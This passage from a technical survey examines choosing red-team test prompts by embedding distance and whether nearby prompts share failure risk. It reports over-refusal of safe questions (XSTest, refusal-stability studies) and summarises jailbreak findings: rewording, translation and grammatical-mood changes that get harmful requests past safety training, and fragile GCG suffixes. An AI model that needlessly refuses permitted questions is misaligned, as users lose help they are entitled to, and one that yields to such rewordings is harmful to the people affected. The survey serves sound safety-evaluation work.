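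A greedy algorithm on a δ-graph would pick the hub first and count most of the pool as covered by that one prompt. Vote-k selection has the same weakness. On a nearest-neighbour graph, requiring links to be mutual reduces the problem, because a hub can then have at most k links. Farthest-point selection instead favours prompts far from the centre. It seldom picks hubs, because they are close to whatever is already in the suite.

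The problem may be less severe for text than this example suggests. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows that central hubs persist under cosine distance, but notes that documents on different topics form separate clusters, so the overall centre may not lie inside any of them. Hubs can still arise within one topic. A tester can find them by counting how many neighbour lists each prompt appears in and reading the prompts with the highest counts.

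### Uneven use of directions

Some embedding models put much of their variation into a few directions, a property called anisotropy. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over dimensions, so a dimension with half of the total variance contributes half of the average squared distance. If that dimension reflects text length, farthest-point selection will mostly spread the suite over lengths, and a graph will mostly link prompts of similar length.

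The embeddings can also share a direction. Suppose every embedding has length 1, with a component of 0.9 along one shared direction and the rest pointing at random. Two unrelated prompts then have a cosine similarity of about 0.81, or a distance of 0.19. At a threshold of 0.4, which is reasonable for some models, any single prompt would cover the entire pool.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. He scored each measure by its rank correlation with the datasets' own labels. He called a model crowded if a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance, which was true of nine models. The best alternative beat cosine similarity by an average of only 0.001 on the ten well-spread models, compared with 0.055 on the crowded ones. A measure that compares the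 rank order of the two embeddings' entries achieved almost all of the gain on the crowded models.

Most models trained specifically to produce embeddings spread them well, so cosine similarity is usually a sensible default. E5-Mistral was an exception, so the 1% test is worth running on any new model. Parupudi found that removing the dominant directions from the crowded models' embeddings restored most of the performance cosine similarity had lost.

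### Topic, negation and technique

Even well-behaved distances are of limited use if the embedding doesn't record the differences that matter. Embeddings record topic most reliably. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used embeddings to group dialogues from three collections of attacks, along with dialogues that users had flagged, into 20 clusters. Reviewers who read the clusters gave most of them names like medicine, racism, politics and mathematics. Hardly any of the names describe how an attack works.

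Negation is harder for embedding models to capture. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the models learning the meaning of words from the surrounding text, because a statement and its opposite tend to occur in similar contexts. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose models failed a simple comparison that required them to recognise a negation.

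Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The software approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned an order to withhold a study drug from certain patients into an order to administer it, and had a similarity of 0.9608 to the original.

Much of the trouble arises because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it changes nearly every word. "Turn the alarm on before you leave" and "Turn the alarm off before you leave" share six of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.75. "Activate the security system when going out" means nearly the same as the first but has an overlap with it of only 0.08. In all 180 comparisons of this kind, reversing the instruction moved the embedding less than restating it did.

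That comparison confounds meaning with wording, so Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap. On these pairs, the best two of nine configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The configuration used in the audited software did no better than chance. The percentages are imprecise because there were only ten pairs of each kind per task, but they are evidence against the common belief that embeddings can't represent negation at all.

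*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the text half of a model that matches images with captions. Adding "not" shifted the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If such a shift is at right angles to the original embedding, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is still about 0.96. The embedding contains information about the negation, but a measure that adds up all the dimensions mostly reflects the other words.

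Removing near-duplicates from a test suite risks discarding tests that have similar wording but different meanings. For example, a request for ways to disable an alarm and a request for ways to stop others from disabling it use similar words but have different purposes. Frias found that a widely used filter, which discards texts with a similarity above 0.95, dropped the text that disagreed with the original between 20% and 90% of the time. The audited software was even worse at detecting changes from "must" to "should" and changes of quantity than at detecting negation.

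Attack technique is a step further removed from wording. The closest controlled test used solutions to mathematical problems. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that, after controlling for obvious differences in wording, cosine distance did not reliably show whether two solutions took different approaches. This result held across four embedding models. Mathematical solutions are only an analogy for attacks, but the result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' objection to measuring diversity with embeddings.

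A specialised embedding can help, but it may miss differences it was not trained to represent. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tried one trained to represent writing style, and the diversity scores computed from it could not detect differences in meaning. A tester who cares about both topic and form may need two embeddings, or a list of techniques with an embedding applied within each.

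### Long prompts and flat maps

An embedding also loses any text that is cut to fit the model's input limit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 embedding models, 16 of which accept at most 512 tokens. If the software cuts a 2,000-token prompt at that limit, the embedding reflects only about the first quarter. Two attacks that share a preamble longer than the limit but end with different requests then have a distance of zero, and any method based on distance will treat the second as a copy.

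A distance of zero between two different prompts is a clear sign that the embedding model truncated them at its input limit. A model with a longer limit avoids this. Embedding each prompt in pieces also works, although averaging the pieces' embeddings dilutes a short request inside a long text.

Reducing the number of dimensions also loses information. One common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which RACC applies to activations. Another is UMAP, which starts from a neighbour graph and looks for a layout in fewer dimensions that preserves the graph's structure. Many researchers use UMAP to draw maps of prompts. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured how well gte-Qwen2 grouped texts by subject and found passages matching a query after each type of reduction, scoring both tasks out of 100.

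| Dimensions kept | Grouping, PCA | Grouping, UMAP | Finding passages, PCA | Finding passages, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 (all) | 68.4 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| 128 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 63.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 31.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

A two-dimensional UMAP map keeps much of the grouping but almost none of the detail about which texts are closest to each other. It can help people see themes, but selecting prompts by distance on the map would be a mistake. PCA with 128 dimensions loses much less, so it is a reasonable way to save computing time.

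Maps can also mislead. Weidinger and colleagues gave human testers specific instructions, such as which rule to attack and which demographic group to target. They concluded from a UMAP map that the resulting dialogues had good coverage and little clustering compared with two earlier collections. But their table of clusters puts 56% of the new dialogues in that collection's three largest clusters, compared with 52% and 43% for the earlier two. The instructions directed testers to those subjects, so the concentration isn't a flaw, but the map didn't make it obvious.

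*TERM* (2026) treats maps of a language model's internal states as qualitative only. On one such map, families of attacks spread over several regions, and some lay close to harmless prompts. The layout changed with the set of harmless prompts included.

### How far embedding models agree

When distances are averaged over many texts, good embedding models often give much the same results, so the choice between them often matters little. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that two models ranked different ways of organising a group of AI agents in the same order of diversity. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), three models agreed closely on the diversity and novelty of sets of responses.

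Agreement on individual neighbours is much weaker. Caspari and colleagues used each model to retrieve the ten passages closest to a query, then divided the number of passages that both models in a pair returned by the number that either returned. Most pairs scored below 0.5, which means they shared at most six of the ten passages. This was so even for models whose embeddings looked very similar when compared as a whole.

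Two studies of how neural networks represent data help to explain the difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected similarity scores for chance agreement. Across models of different kinds of data, such as images and text, significant agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for the links that join a whole dataset together. Agreement weakened as the study applied a stricter requirement that linked items also have matching distances.

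A distance threshold chosen for one embedding model should therefore not be reused with another. Neighbour graphs based on rank should transfer between models better than δ-graphs. Farthest-point selection seems the most sensitive to a change of model, because each pick depends on a single largest distance and an early change affects every later pick.

### Checking a selection

The easiest check is to compare the distance to the nearest neighbour with the average distance, as Beyer and colleagues advise. If the nearest neighbour of a typical prompt in a pool is at distance 1.2 and the average distance is 1.3, there is little reason to trust the neighbours until someone has read a sample of pairs.

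The next is to embed the pool with a second model, ideally from a different developer. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) uses a simple measure of local agreement:

overlap = average over prompts of (number of shared neighbours among the k nearest) / k.

With k = 10 and a pool of 1,000, unrelated embeddings would score about 0.01.

The tester can then measure the coverage of the suite chosen with the first model using the second model, alongside random suites of the same size. Suppose the suite covers 70% of the pool under the first model and 45% under the second, where random suites cover 44%. Its advantage then exists only in the first model's distances. This is a better comparison than repeating the selection with the second model and counting the prompts that both suites contain, because equally broad suites can share few prompts. If a pool consists of 100 attacks in ten wordings each,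 two suites that pick one wording of every attack at random will share only about ten prompts.

Two embedding models can share a weakness, such as poor sensitivity to negation, so it is useful to add a different kind of measure. Word overlap takes almost no computing, and compression distance did better than embeddings in the trial on 46 ordinary tasks. The pairs worth reading are those on which the measures disagree. A small embedding distance with little word overlap suggests a paraphrase, or an embedding that reflects only the topic. When two prompts are nearly identical by both measures, a tester should still check for a changed "not", number or name before deleting one.

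Compression distance needs a control because it also depends on the texts' length and character frequencies. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) computed it again on copies of the texts with their bytes shuffled, which preserves length and character frequencies but destroys everything else. They then used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones and kept only the difference between the real and predicted distances. A tester who does the same can see whether two prompts are far apart because of their content or merely because one is much longer.

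## Whether nearby prompts carry similar risk

Distance-based coverage is worth having only if a test also gives information about the untested prompts around it. Written as a formula, the assumption is that some number L satisfies

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

for every pair of prompts x and y, where p is the failure probability and d is the distance. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and L limits how steeply risk can change. The two remarks about the weather, for example, had a Euclidean distance of 0.817. Their failure probabilities could differ by as much as 0.817 if L = 1, but by at most 0.08 if L = 0.1.

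### What the assumption would guarantee

Suppose every tested prompt has a failure probability of at most ε, and the suite has covering radius r. Let x be any prompt in the pool and c its nearest tested prompt. Then

p(x) ≤ p(c) + L × d(x, c) ≤ ε + L × r.

The derivation looks at one pair at a time, so it doesn't need the triangle inequality and also works with cosine distance. With ε = 0.01, it gives these limits:

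| L | Covering radius | Highest possible failure probability in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.1 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At L = 1 and r = 0.6, the pool could contain a prompt that fails 61% of the time, so the guarantee is almost worthless. Yet 0.6 is not a large radius, since in Euclidean distance it means that every prompt in the pool has a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 to a tested one. Lowering the possible failure rate to 5% would require a radius of 0.04, and the suite would need a near-copy of every prompt in the pool.

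Establishing ε also takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails at most 1% of the time on each of 100 tested prompts, a tester would need to run each prompt about 757 times without a failure, or about 75,700 times in total.

L is even harder to establish, because tests can show that a proposed value is too low but never that it is high enough. If two prompts 0.1 apart have failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.92, L must be at least 9. Testing a million pairs with gentler slopes would not rule out a steeper slope between two untested prompts.

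The guarantee also applies only to prompts in the pool. A new prompt at distance s from the suite has a limit of ε + L × s, and s can be much larger than r. A few hundred prompts leave large gaps in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and attackers can write prompts that fall in those gaps.

A claim about the average is easier to support. Averaging the inequality over the pool gives

average failure probability ≤ ε + L × (average distance to the suite).

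In the eight-prompt pool, the suite {1, 12} has a covering radius of 18 but an average distance of 3. With L = 0.01, the limit is ε + 0.18 for the worst prompt and ε + 0.03 for the average one. The average limit may be enough for a pool sampled from ordinary traffic, but not against an attacker, who needs only the worst prompt.

### A similar bound for training classifiers

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from active learning. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that a classifier trained on a chosen set of labelled images satisfies, with probability at least 1 − γ,

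|average loss on the pool − average loss on the labelled images| ≤ r × (λ₁ + λ₂ × M × C) + √(M² × log(1/γ) / 2n).

Here r is the covering radius of the labelled images, M is the largest possible loss, C is the number of classes and n is the size of the pool. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ play the role of L by limiting how quickly the loss and the probability of each label change with distance. The theorem also assumes that the trained classifier has zero loss on every labelled image, which is analogous to every tested prompt passing.

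Sener and Savarese used farthest-point selection to minimise r, the only part of the main term that depends on the selection. But their bound limits the average loss of a classifier trained on the selected images, whereas a tester doesn't train the model and wants to know about individual prompts. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With two classes, M = 1, both constants equal to 1 and r = 0.6, the main term is 1.8, although the loss can't exceed 1.

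Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, worked out when this bound can be informative. Suppose each image has one correct label, and let Δ be the smallest distance between two images with different labels. The probability of a label falls from 1 to 0 over that distance, so λ₂ is at least 1/Δ. The bound is therefore below the maximum loss only if r is less than Δ/C. In a pool of 1,297 small images of handwritten digits, Δ was 1.22 and there were ten classes, so the radius had to be below 0.12. The two closest images were 0.33 apart, so only labelling the entire pool would achieve such a radius.

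Equilbey also proved a version without the factor C, but it still requires r to be less than Δ. When r is that small, every image has the same label as its nearest labelled image, so copying labels from the nearest neighbour would already classify the whole pool correctly. Farthest-point selection needed labels for 54% of the digits to reach such a radius, and for between 88% and 93% of a second pool of 2,000 images, depending on the distance.

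The same reasoning applies to a language model that always or never fails on a given prompt. If the closest pair of passing and failing prompts is Δ apart, L is at least 1/Δ, so ε + L × r can be below 1 only when r is less than Δ. A value of 1 or more guarantees nothing. If r is less than Δ, no failing prompt can have a passing one as its nearest tested neighbour, so a suite that passes completely proves that the whole pool passes.

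Equilbey also checked whether a bound too loose to certify anything can still help choose better selections, and found that a smaller radius did not consistently go with a smaller gap between the two average losses. On the second pool, farthest-point selection led to more classification errors than random choice when the distance had not been learned from labels. It did better than random choice on both pools when a network relearned the distance after each round of labelling. Minimising the average distance instead of the radius gave fewer errors than random choice in every setting tried on the images.

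### Failures among a prompt's neighbours

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* provides the most direct evidence that nearby prompts carry similar risk in language models. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They ran each prompt five times, then made a separate set of 150 runs. A hidden failure is a prompt that passed all of the first five runs but failed at least once in the 150.

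Qwen passed the first five runs on 4,923 prompts, of which 790 (16.0%) were hidden failures. Gemma passed the first five on 5,610 prompts, of which 214 (3.8%) were hidden failures. All these prompts had the same record of five passes, so the question was whether anything else could predict which ones would fail.

One method scored each prompt by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had failed in the first five runs, so a prompt with 4 failed neighbours scored 0.2. The researchers then counted the hidden failures among the highest-scoring 10% of prompts. The table compares the result with those of other rankings.

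| Ranking | Qwen, hidden failures in top 493 | Gemma, hidden failures in top 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 35 |
| Failures among 20 nearest neighbours | 183 | 39 |
| Similarity to the five closest failing prompts | 190 | 36 |
| Model trained on 35 simple text features | 196 | 24 |
| Model trained on embeddings | 193 | 37 |
| Model trained on both | 201 | 40 |

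The neighbour ranking found 2.31 times as many hidden failures as chance for Qwen and 1.82 times as many for Gemma. The researchers sorted the prompts by intent and never used a prompt's own intent group to score it, so near-duplicates can't explain this result. Failures on different requests about related subjects helped to predict where others would turn up.

The embedding wasn't essential. For Qwen, features such as word counts, readability and keywords did as well. For Gemma, starting with the longest prompts found 35 hidden failures, compared with 39 for the neighbour ranking. With so few failures, that difference is well within chance, so part of what the neighbour ranking captured may just be prompt length.

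The judge's errors may also explain some of the pattern. One of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 80%. The judge had flagged 90 of these responses, and the researcher considered 17 of those acceptable. One false alarm in 150 runs is enough for a prompt to count as a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the responses to a prompt that never fails, the prompt has a 14% chance of being counted. If the judge made more of these mistakes on certain subjects, a prompt's neighbours would predict both the judge's errors and the model's.

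A smaller test used Qwen and 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT. The top 10% contained one to three hidden failures, depending on the system prompt and the definition of failure. That is too few to confirm or refute the main result.

Even if every label is correct, the results show only that average risk varies from one region of the embedding space to another. Of the 493 Qwen prompts with the worst neighbours, 310 (63%) passed all 150 further runs. Risk differed a good deal between close neighbours, so L cannot be small, though the ranking could still be useful.

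### The same request in different words

Rewording a request tests whether very similar prompts carry similar risk. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and prepared four alternatives to each: a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of two languages and an indirect version. They sent all five forms to five models and had another language model judge the responses.

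Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests drew a safe response in their original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Five attempts find more failures than one even if wording makes no difference, so the researchers also sent the original wording five times to two of the models. In that test, none of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one. The temperature was 0, but 98% of one model's repeated responses differed in their exact words.

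The rewording seldom changed the request itself. Zhou and colleagues had the judge rate whether each version kept the original intent, then excluded those that did not. With those versions excluded, the share of requests with at least one unsafe response fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed the same for the other two models they report.

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons between a new form and the original, six were statistically significant, and in most of those the new form produced fewer unsafe responses. A tester therefore can't just switch to the worst form. On average, a single form exposed about 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, while three forms exposed about 85%. Selecting prompts by distance in meaning tends to keep one wording of each request, which here would have missed nearly half of the vulnerable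 requests.

The same results also suggest that failures cluster by request. If the five forms had failed independently, 26% to 58% of the requests would have failed in at least one form, depending on the model, but only 12% to 28% did. A request that fails in one form is therefore more likely than average to fail in another, so its rewordings are good candidates for the next test, although testing one doesn't replace testing the others.

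Grammar alone can have a larger effect. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, such as statements and questions in different tenses, and tried each version ten times on 16 models. They counted a request as successful if any of the ten attempts worked. The success rate for the worst form was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for the original commands.

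Counting any success in ten tries makes the change look larger than it is for a single response. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model, the worst form raised success by 60 points over ten tries but by only 24 points with one deterministic response, which is still a large change for a request whose meaning stayed the same.

Klerings and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A simple classifier trained on a model's activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 70% accuracy, which is only moderately better than guessing. That accuracy stayed steady across grammatical forms, while the attack success rate changed greatly. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening an internal feature associated with commands made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered in the other forms. Strengthening random features did so only 18% of the time.

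The researchers traced the weakness to safety training examples that were mostly commands. Training one model on more varied grammar reduced the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8%. How quickly risk changes with distance therefore depends on the model as well as the embedding, and the next version of a model can have a very different L even though every prompt keeps the same coordinates.

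Neither of these studies reports how far apart the versions were in an embedding. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) measured similarity among about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it answered. Some refused prompts had an average similarity of 0.9 or more to these neighbours, which is a cosine distance of at most 0.1. If needless refusal counts as the failure and the verdicts are stable, L must be at least 10 for these pairs, so the guarantee is empty for any radius of 0.1 or more.

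Not all of these prompts were true paraphrases. The automatic check accepted any rewrite with a similarity of at least 0.60 to its original, so the two remarks about the weather, which scored 0.666, would have passed. Anonto and colleagues also identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "cannot", which can appear in helpful answers. The exact amount of inconsistency is therefore uncertain.

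### When the meaning changes as well

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite of questions with similar wording but different meanings, a difference that embeddings often miss. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions that the researchers made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a program) becomes one about killing a person.

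A good model should answer the safe question in such a pair and refuse the unsafe one, so its chance of refusing must change sharply between two similar prompts. Its failure probability can still be low for both, if a failure is any wrong decision, whether a needless refusal or a dangerous answer. A model that refuses both because of the word "kill" has a chance of refusing that changes less between them, but it fails on the safe question. Llama 2, with its 2023 system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions. GPT-4 at that time fully refused 6.4% of them, and refused all but one of the unsafe ones.

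Many adversarial suites count only dangerous answers as failures. A harmless prompt then almost always passes, because there is nothing dangerous to reveal, and its result gives no information about the harmful prompt beside it. A suite with many harmless prompts near harmful ones can therefore have a small covering radius while testing few of the harmful ones.

XSTest pairs and reworded requests both show that nearby prompts can differ in risk, but they need different remedies. A more precise embedding would help with XSTest pairs by moving questions with different meanings apart. It would make the problem worse for reworded requests, because it would place two wordings of the same request closer together, so the same difference in risk would occur over a shorter distance. For these requests, a tester needs a distance that also reflects wording and grammar, or a rule that each important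 request appears in several forms.

When two neighbouring prompts give different results, a tester should read both to check that they make the same request before treating the pair as evidence against smoothness. Running both again also helps, since a prompt that fails with probability 0.1 will give different results on two runs 18% of the time.

### Attacks that a few changed characters can break

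The character strings that attacks like GCG append to a request can be fragile. SmoothLLM, a defence that answers several randomly altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote, came with a proof that assumed any such attack fails completely once a certain number of characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found a gradual decline. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

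success rate after k changed characters ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives about 31% with no characters changed, 15% with two changed and 4% with six. The curve never falls by more than about 11 percentage points per changed character, so it satisfies a Lipschitz condition if distance is the number of changed characters.

That holds only for the average, though, and a smooth average doesn't show that any single attack weakens gradually. If one attack stops working after one change, another after three and a third after six, each fails suddenly, but their average declines in steps that look smoother as more attacks are added.

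A string that fails may be only a few characters away from one that works, so a test suite can contain many harmless strings that closely resemble a successful attack.

### Learning how far risk spreads

A tester can estimate from the results how well one prompt's result predicts another's, instead of choosing L in advance. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point and how uncertain that prediction is. It treats the results at any set of points as jointly normally distributed. The correlation between two points is typically a function of the distance between them (*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, 2026).

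With a single tested prompt at distance d, the prediction is

estimate = m + k(d) / (k(0) + σ²) × (observed rate − m)

variance = k(0) − k(d)² / (k(0) + σ²),

where m is the failure rate expected before testing, σ² is the noise in the observation, and k is a function that shrinks with distance. A common choice is k(d) = k(0) × e^(−d² / 2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ determines how far the influence of a test extends.

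For example, let m = 0.1, k(0) = 0.04, σ² = 0.01 and ℓ = 0.3, and suppose the tested prompt failed in half of its runs.

| Distance from the tested prompt | Estimated failure rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For a prompt at distance 0.9, the estimate is 0.10, the same as before the test, and nearly as uncertain. A coverage threshold of 1 would still count that prompt as covered.

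The program chooses the values of ℓ and the other constants that make the observed results most probable. If neighbouring prompts often give different results, the fitted length scale will be short or the noise level high, and each test will have little influence on the predictions around it. The method still assumes that the same relationship between distance and risk holds everywhere, unless the tester uses a more flexible model. A single sharp change in an untested region will not appear in the estimates.

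*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combines a language model that proposes tests with Gaussian processes over text embeddings. The language model describes each test with one keyword from each of several lists. The program runs the test, updates the Gaussian processes with the result, and occasionally replaces the language model's proposal with the test that has the highest predicted chance of failure.

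The researchers first tried this on image classifiers that recognised coloured digits, with 100 combinations of digit and colour. They created weaknesses by leaving some combinations out of the training data. The search found failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when ten random combinations were missing. A missing colour was the easiest to find because the digits had similar embeddings, so the failures lay close together.

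Martin and colleagues then tested a system with no planted weaknesses, which detects other aircraft in video. Five categories, such as cloud cover and background, gave 1,440 combinations, and the guided search found failures faster than random sampling. They warn that a search concentrated on known patterns can miss failures separate from them. They did not test language models, and 1,440 combinations of scene conditions are far more orderly than the space of possible prompts.

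Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, did apply Gaussian processes to language models, mainly on ordinary reasoning questions and on how well a model's safety judgments matched human ones. To find failures, their method first keeps the prompts for which

estimate + β × standard deviation ≥ λ,

where λ is the score that counts as a failure and β sets how much allowance to make for uncertainty. It then tests the most uncertain of these. With β = 1 and λ = 0.4, this sum is 0.51, 0.46 and 0.30 for the three rows in the table above. The method would choose the prompt at distance 0.3, which is close enough to a failure to be suspicious but far enough away to be informative.

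The choice of distance measure made a great difference. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues estimated the average error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks after running 1% of each. When they used distances from an ordinary embedding, their estimates were more accurate than those from random sampling on only two benchmarks. When they ignored earlier results and started every prompt at an expected error rate of 0.5, estimates using the same embedding were more accurate than random sampling on six, so the embedding's performance was inconsistent.

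Measuring similarity with the past scores of other models gave much better results. Under this measure, two prompts are similar if the same models tend to fail on both, whatever the prompts are about. The resulting estimates beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. The measure requires results from other models on the same prompts, so it can't be computed for a newly written attack. But for an existing pool, it replaces the assumption that similar texts carry similar risk with direct evidence of which prompts the same models tend to fail on.

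### Choosing the next test or clearing the rest

A ranking is useful if prompts near known failures fail more often than average, even if there are many exceptions. Declaring untested prompts safe requires almost no exceptions. On AIRBench, the neighbour ranking was useful but could not show that untested prompts were safe. The top tenth of Qwen's prompts had more than twice the overall rate of hidden failures, but the other nine-tenths still contained 607 of the 790 hidden failures. Of those lower-ranked prompts, 13.7% were hidden failures, barely below the overall 16.0%. For Gemma, the rate was 3.5% among lower-ranked prompts and 3.8% overall.

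A tester with these results could reasonably test the top tenth next, but could not assume the rest was safe and skip it. Broadwater and Broadwater likewise describe their scores as a way to decide where to collect evidence, not as a safety certificate.

Testers can check whether distance can at least rank the prompts in their own pool by risk. They can run a few hundred randomly chosen prompts several times each, remove rewordings of the same request, and compare the failure rates of prompts whose nearest neighbour failed and prompts whose nearest neighbour passed. If 30% of the first group fail and 8% of the second, distance is a good guide to which prompt to test next. If the rates are about equal, selecting prompts by distance may still remove duplicates, but it won't find failures any sooner. Testers need to repeat the check when the model changes, since new safety training can change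 which prompts fail.

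## Comparing criteria and deciding when to stop testing

Even where nearby prompts tend to fail together, a tester still has to find out whether choosing prompts by a coverage criterion finds more failures than choosing them at random. Across many suites, coverage and the number of failures found nearly always rise together, because adding prompts to a suite tends to raise both. That correlation therefore doesn't show that the criterion is better than random choice.

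Suppose random suites of 10 prompts cover about 20% of a pool and expose two kinds of failure, while random suites of 100 cover about 70% and expose eight. If the suites of 100 that cover 75% expose no more kinds of failure than those that cover 65%, then coverage predicts failures across all the suites only because larger suites both cover more and expose more.

### Code coverage and suite size

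Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, looked for this effect in five large Java programs. They drew random suites from the developers' own tests, 1,000 for each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on) and 31,000 in total. They used a tool to make thousands of faulty copies of each program through small changes, such as reversing a condition. They measured a suite's effectiveness as the share of faulty copies it detected, then calculated the rank correlation between effectiveness and coverage.

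For Joda Time, a date-handling library, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.85 across all suite sizes but essentially zero among suites of the same size. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 across all sizes to between 0.46 and 0.85 at a fixed size, so coverage was still somewhat informative there. Stricter kinds of code coverage gave nearly the same results as statement coverage.

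The correlation also depended on how effectiveness was measured. For the database HSQLDB, coverage correlated at 0.81 with the share of all faulty copies that a suite detected, but at −0.35 with the share it detected among those whose faults were in code it ran. The broader suites ran more code but checked it less thoroughly. A broad suite that runs each prompt once has a similar weakness, since *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* found failures among prompts that had passed five times.

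Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) dispute this way of controlling for size in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Developers write more tests to exercise more behaviour, so a large suite may result from seeking coverage. Holding size fixed then removes part of the effect under study.

They also show that a correlation can be low for purely statistical reasons. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests expose a real fault, so a random suite with 10% of the tests finds it 91% of the time. Because nearly every suite finds the fault, outcomes vary little, and the correlation cannot exceed about 0.56 however good the score is. This limit applies to yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't directly affect Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of faults found. It would affect a tester who records only whether each suite found a particular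 weakness.

Chen and colleagues therefore compare suites of equal size without using correlations. For each of 231 real faults, their program goes through the tests in random order, keeps each one that adds coverage, and records after each addition whether the suite has found the fault. It repeats this 100 times per fault. Suites chosen for code coverage found the faults more often than random suites of the same size. Coverage can thus be useful for choosing tests even where the coverage score is a poor measure of a finished suite's quality.

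### A fair trial for prompts

The same design works for language models. The tester fixes the pool and the budget, then builds suites with each criterion and others at random, all with the same number of prompts and the same number of responses per prompt. Equal numbers aren't enough if the prompts differ greatly in the compute they need, as a twenty-turn conversation and a single question do. Responses used to select prompts also count towards the budget. For example, weighting requests by disagreement required twelve models to answer every request first.

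A rising coverage score can't replace this trial. Neuron coverage rose almost as much for altered texts that a model still classified correctly as for those it misclassified.

The random baseline needs repetition too, or a calculation. If K of the N prompts in a pool expose a weakness, a random suite of n prompts finds it with probability

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This assumes that the K prompts fail every time. With 10 such prompts in a pool of 1,000, a random suite of 50 finds the weakness 40% of the time, so one farthest-point suite that finds it proves very little. The tester should repeat the selection from many starting prompts and report the spread of results.

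Two methods can have the same final success rate even though one needs far fewer tries. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) records how many attack strategies a tester tries on each harmful goal before one succeeds, and plots the share of goals broken against the number of strategies tried. For example, two methods might both break eight out of ten goals within 20 tries for each goal, but one might reach eight by the third try and the other only by the eighteenth.

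When the trial ends also matters, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the criterion beats random choice may eventually get that result by luck. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the researchers stopped after looking at the data instead of following their original design, so they treat their confidence intervals as descriptive.

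A criterion that beats random choice on one model may not do so on another, so it needs to be tested again on each new model. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl compared coverage criteria on nine image models by how many failures the suites revealed, how closely the suites resembled expected inputs, and how much the models improved after retraining on them. The results depended heavily on the dataset, the model and the criterion's settings.

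### Counting kinds of failure and correcting the judge

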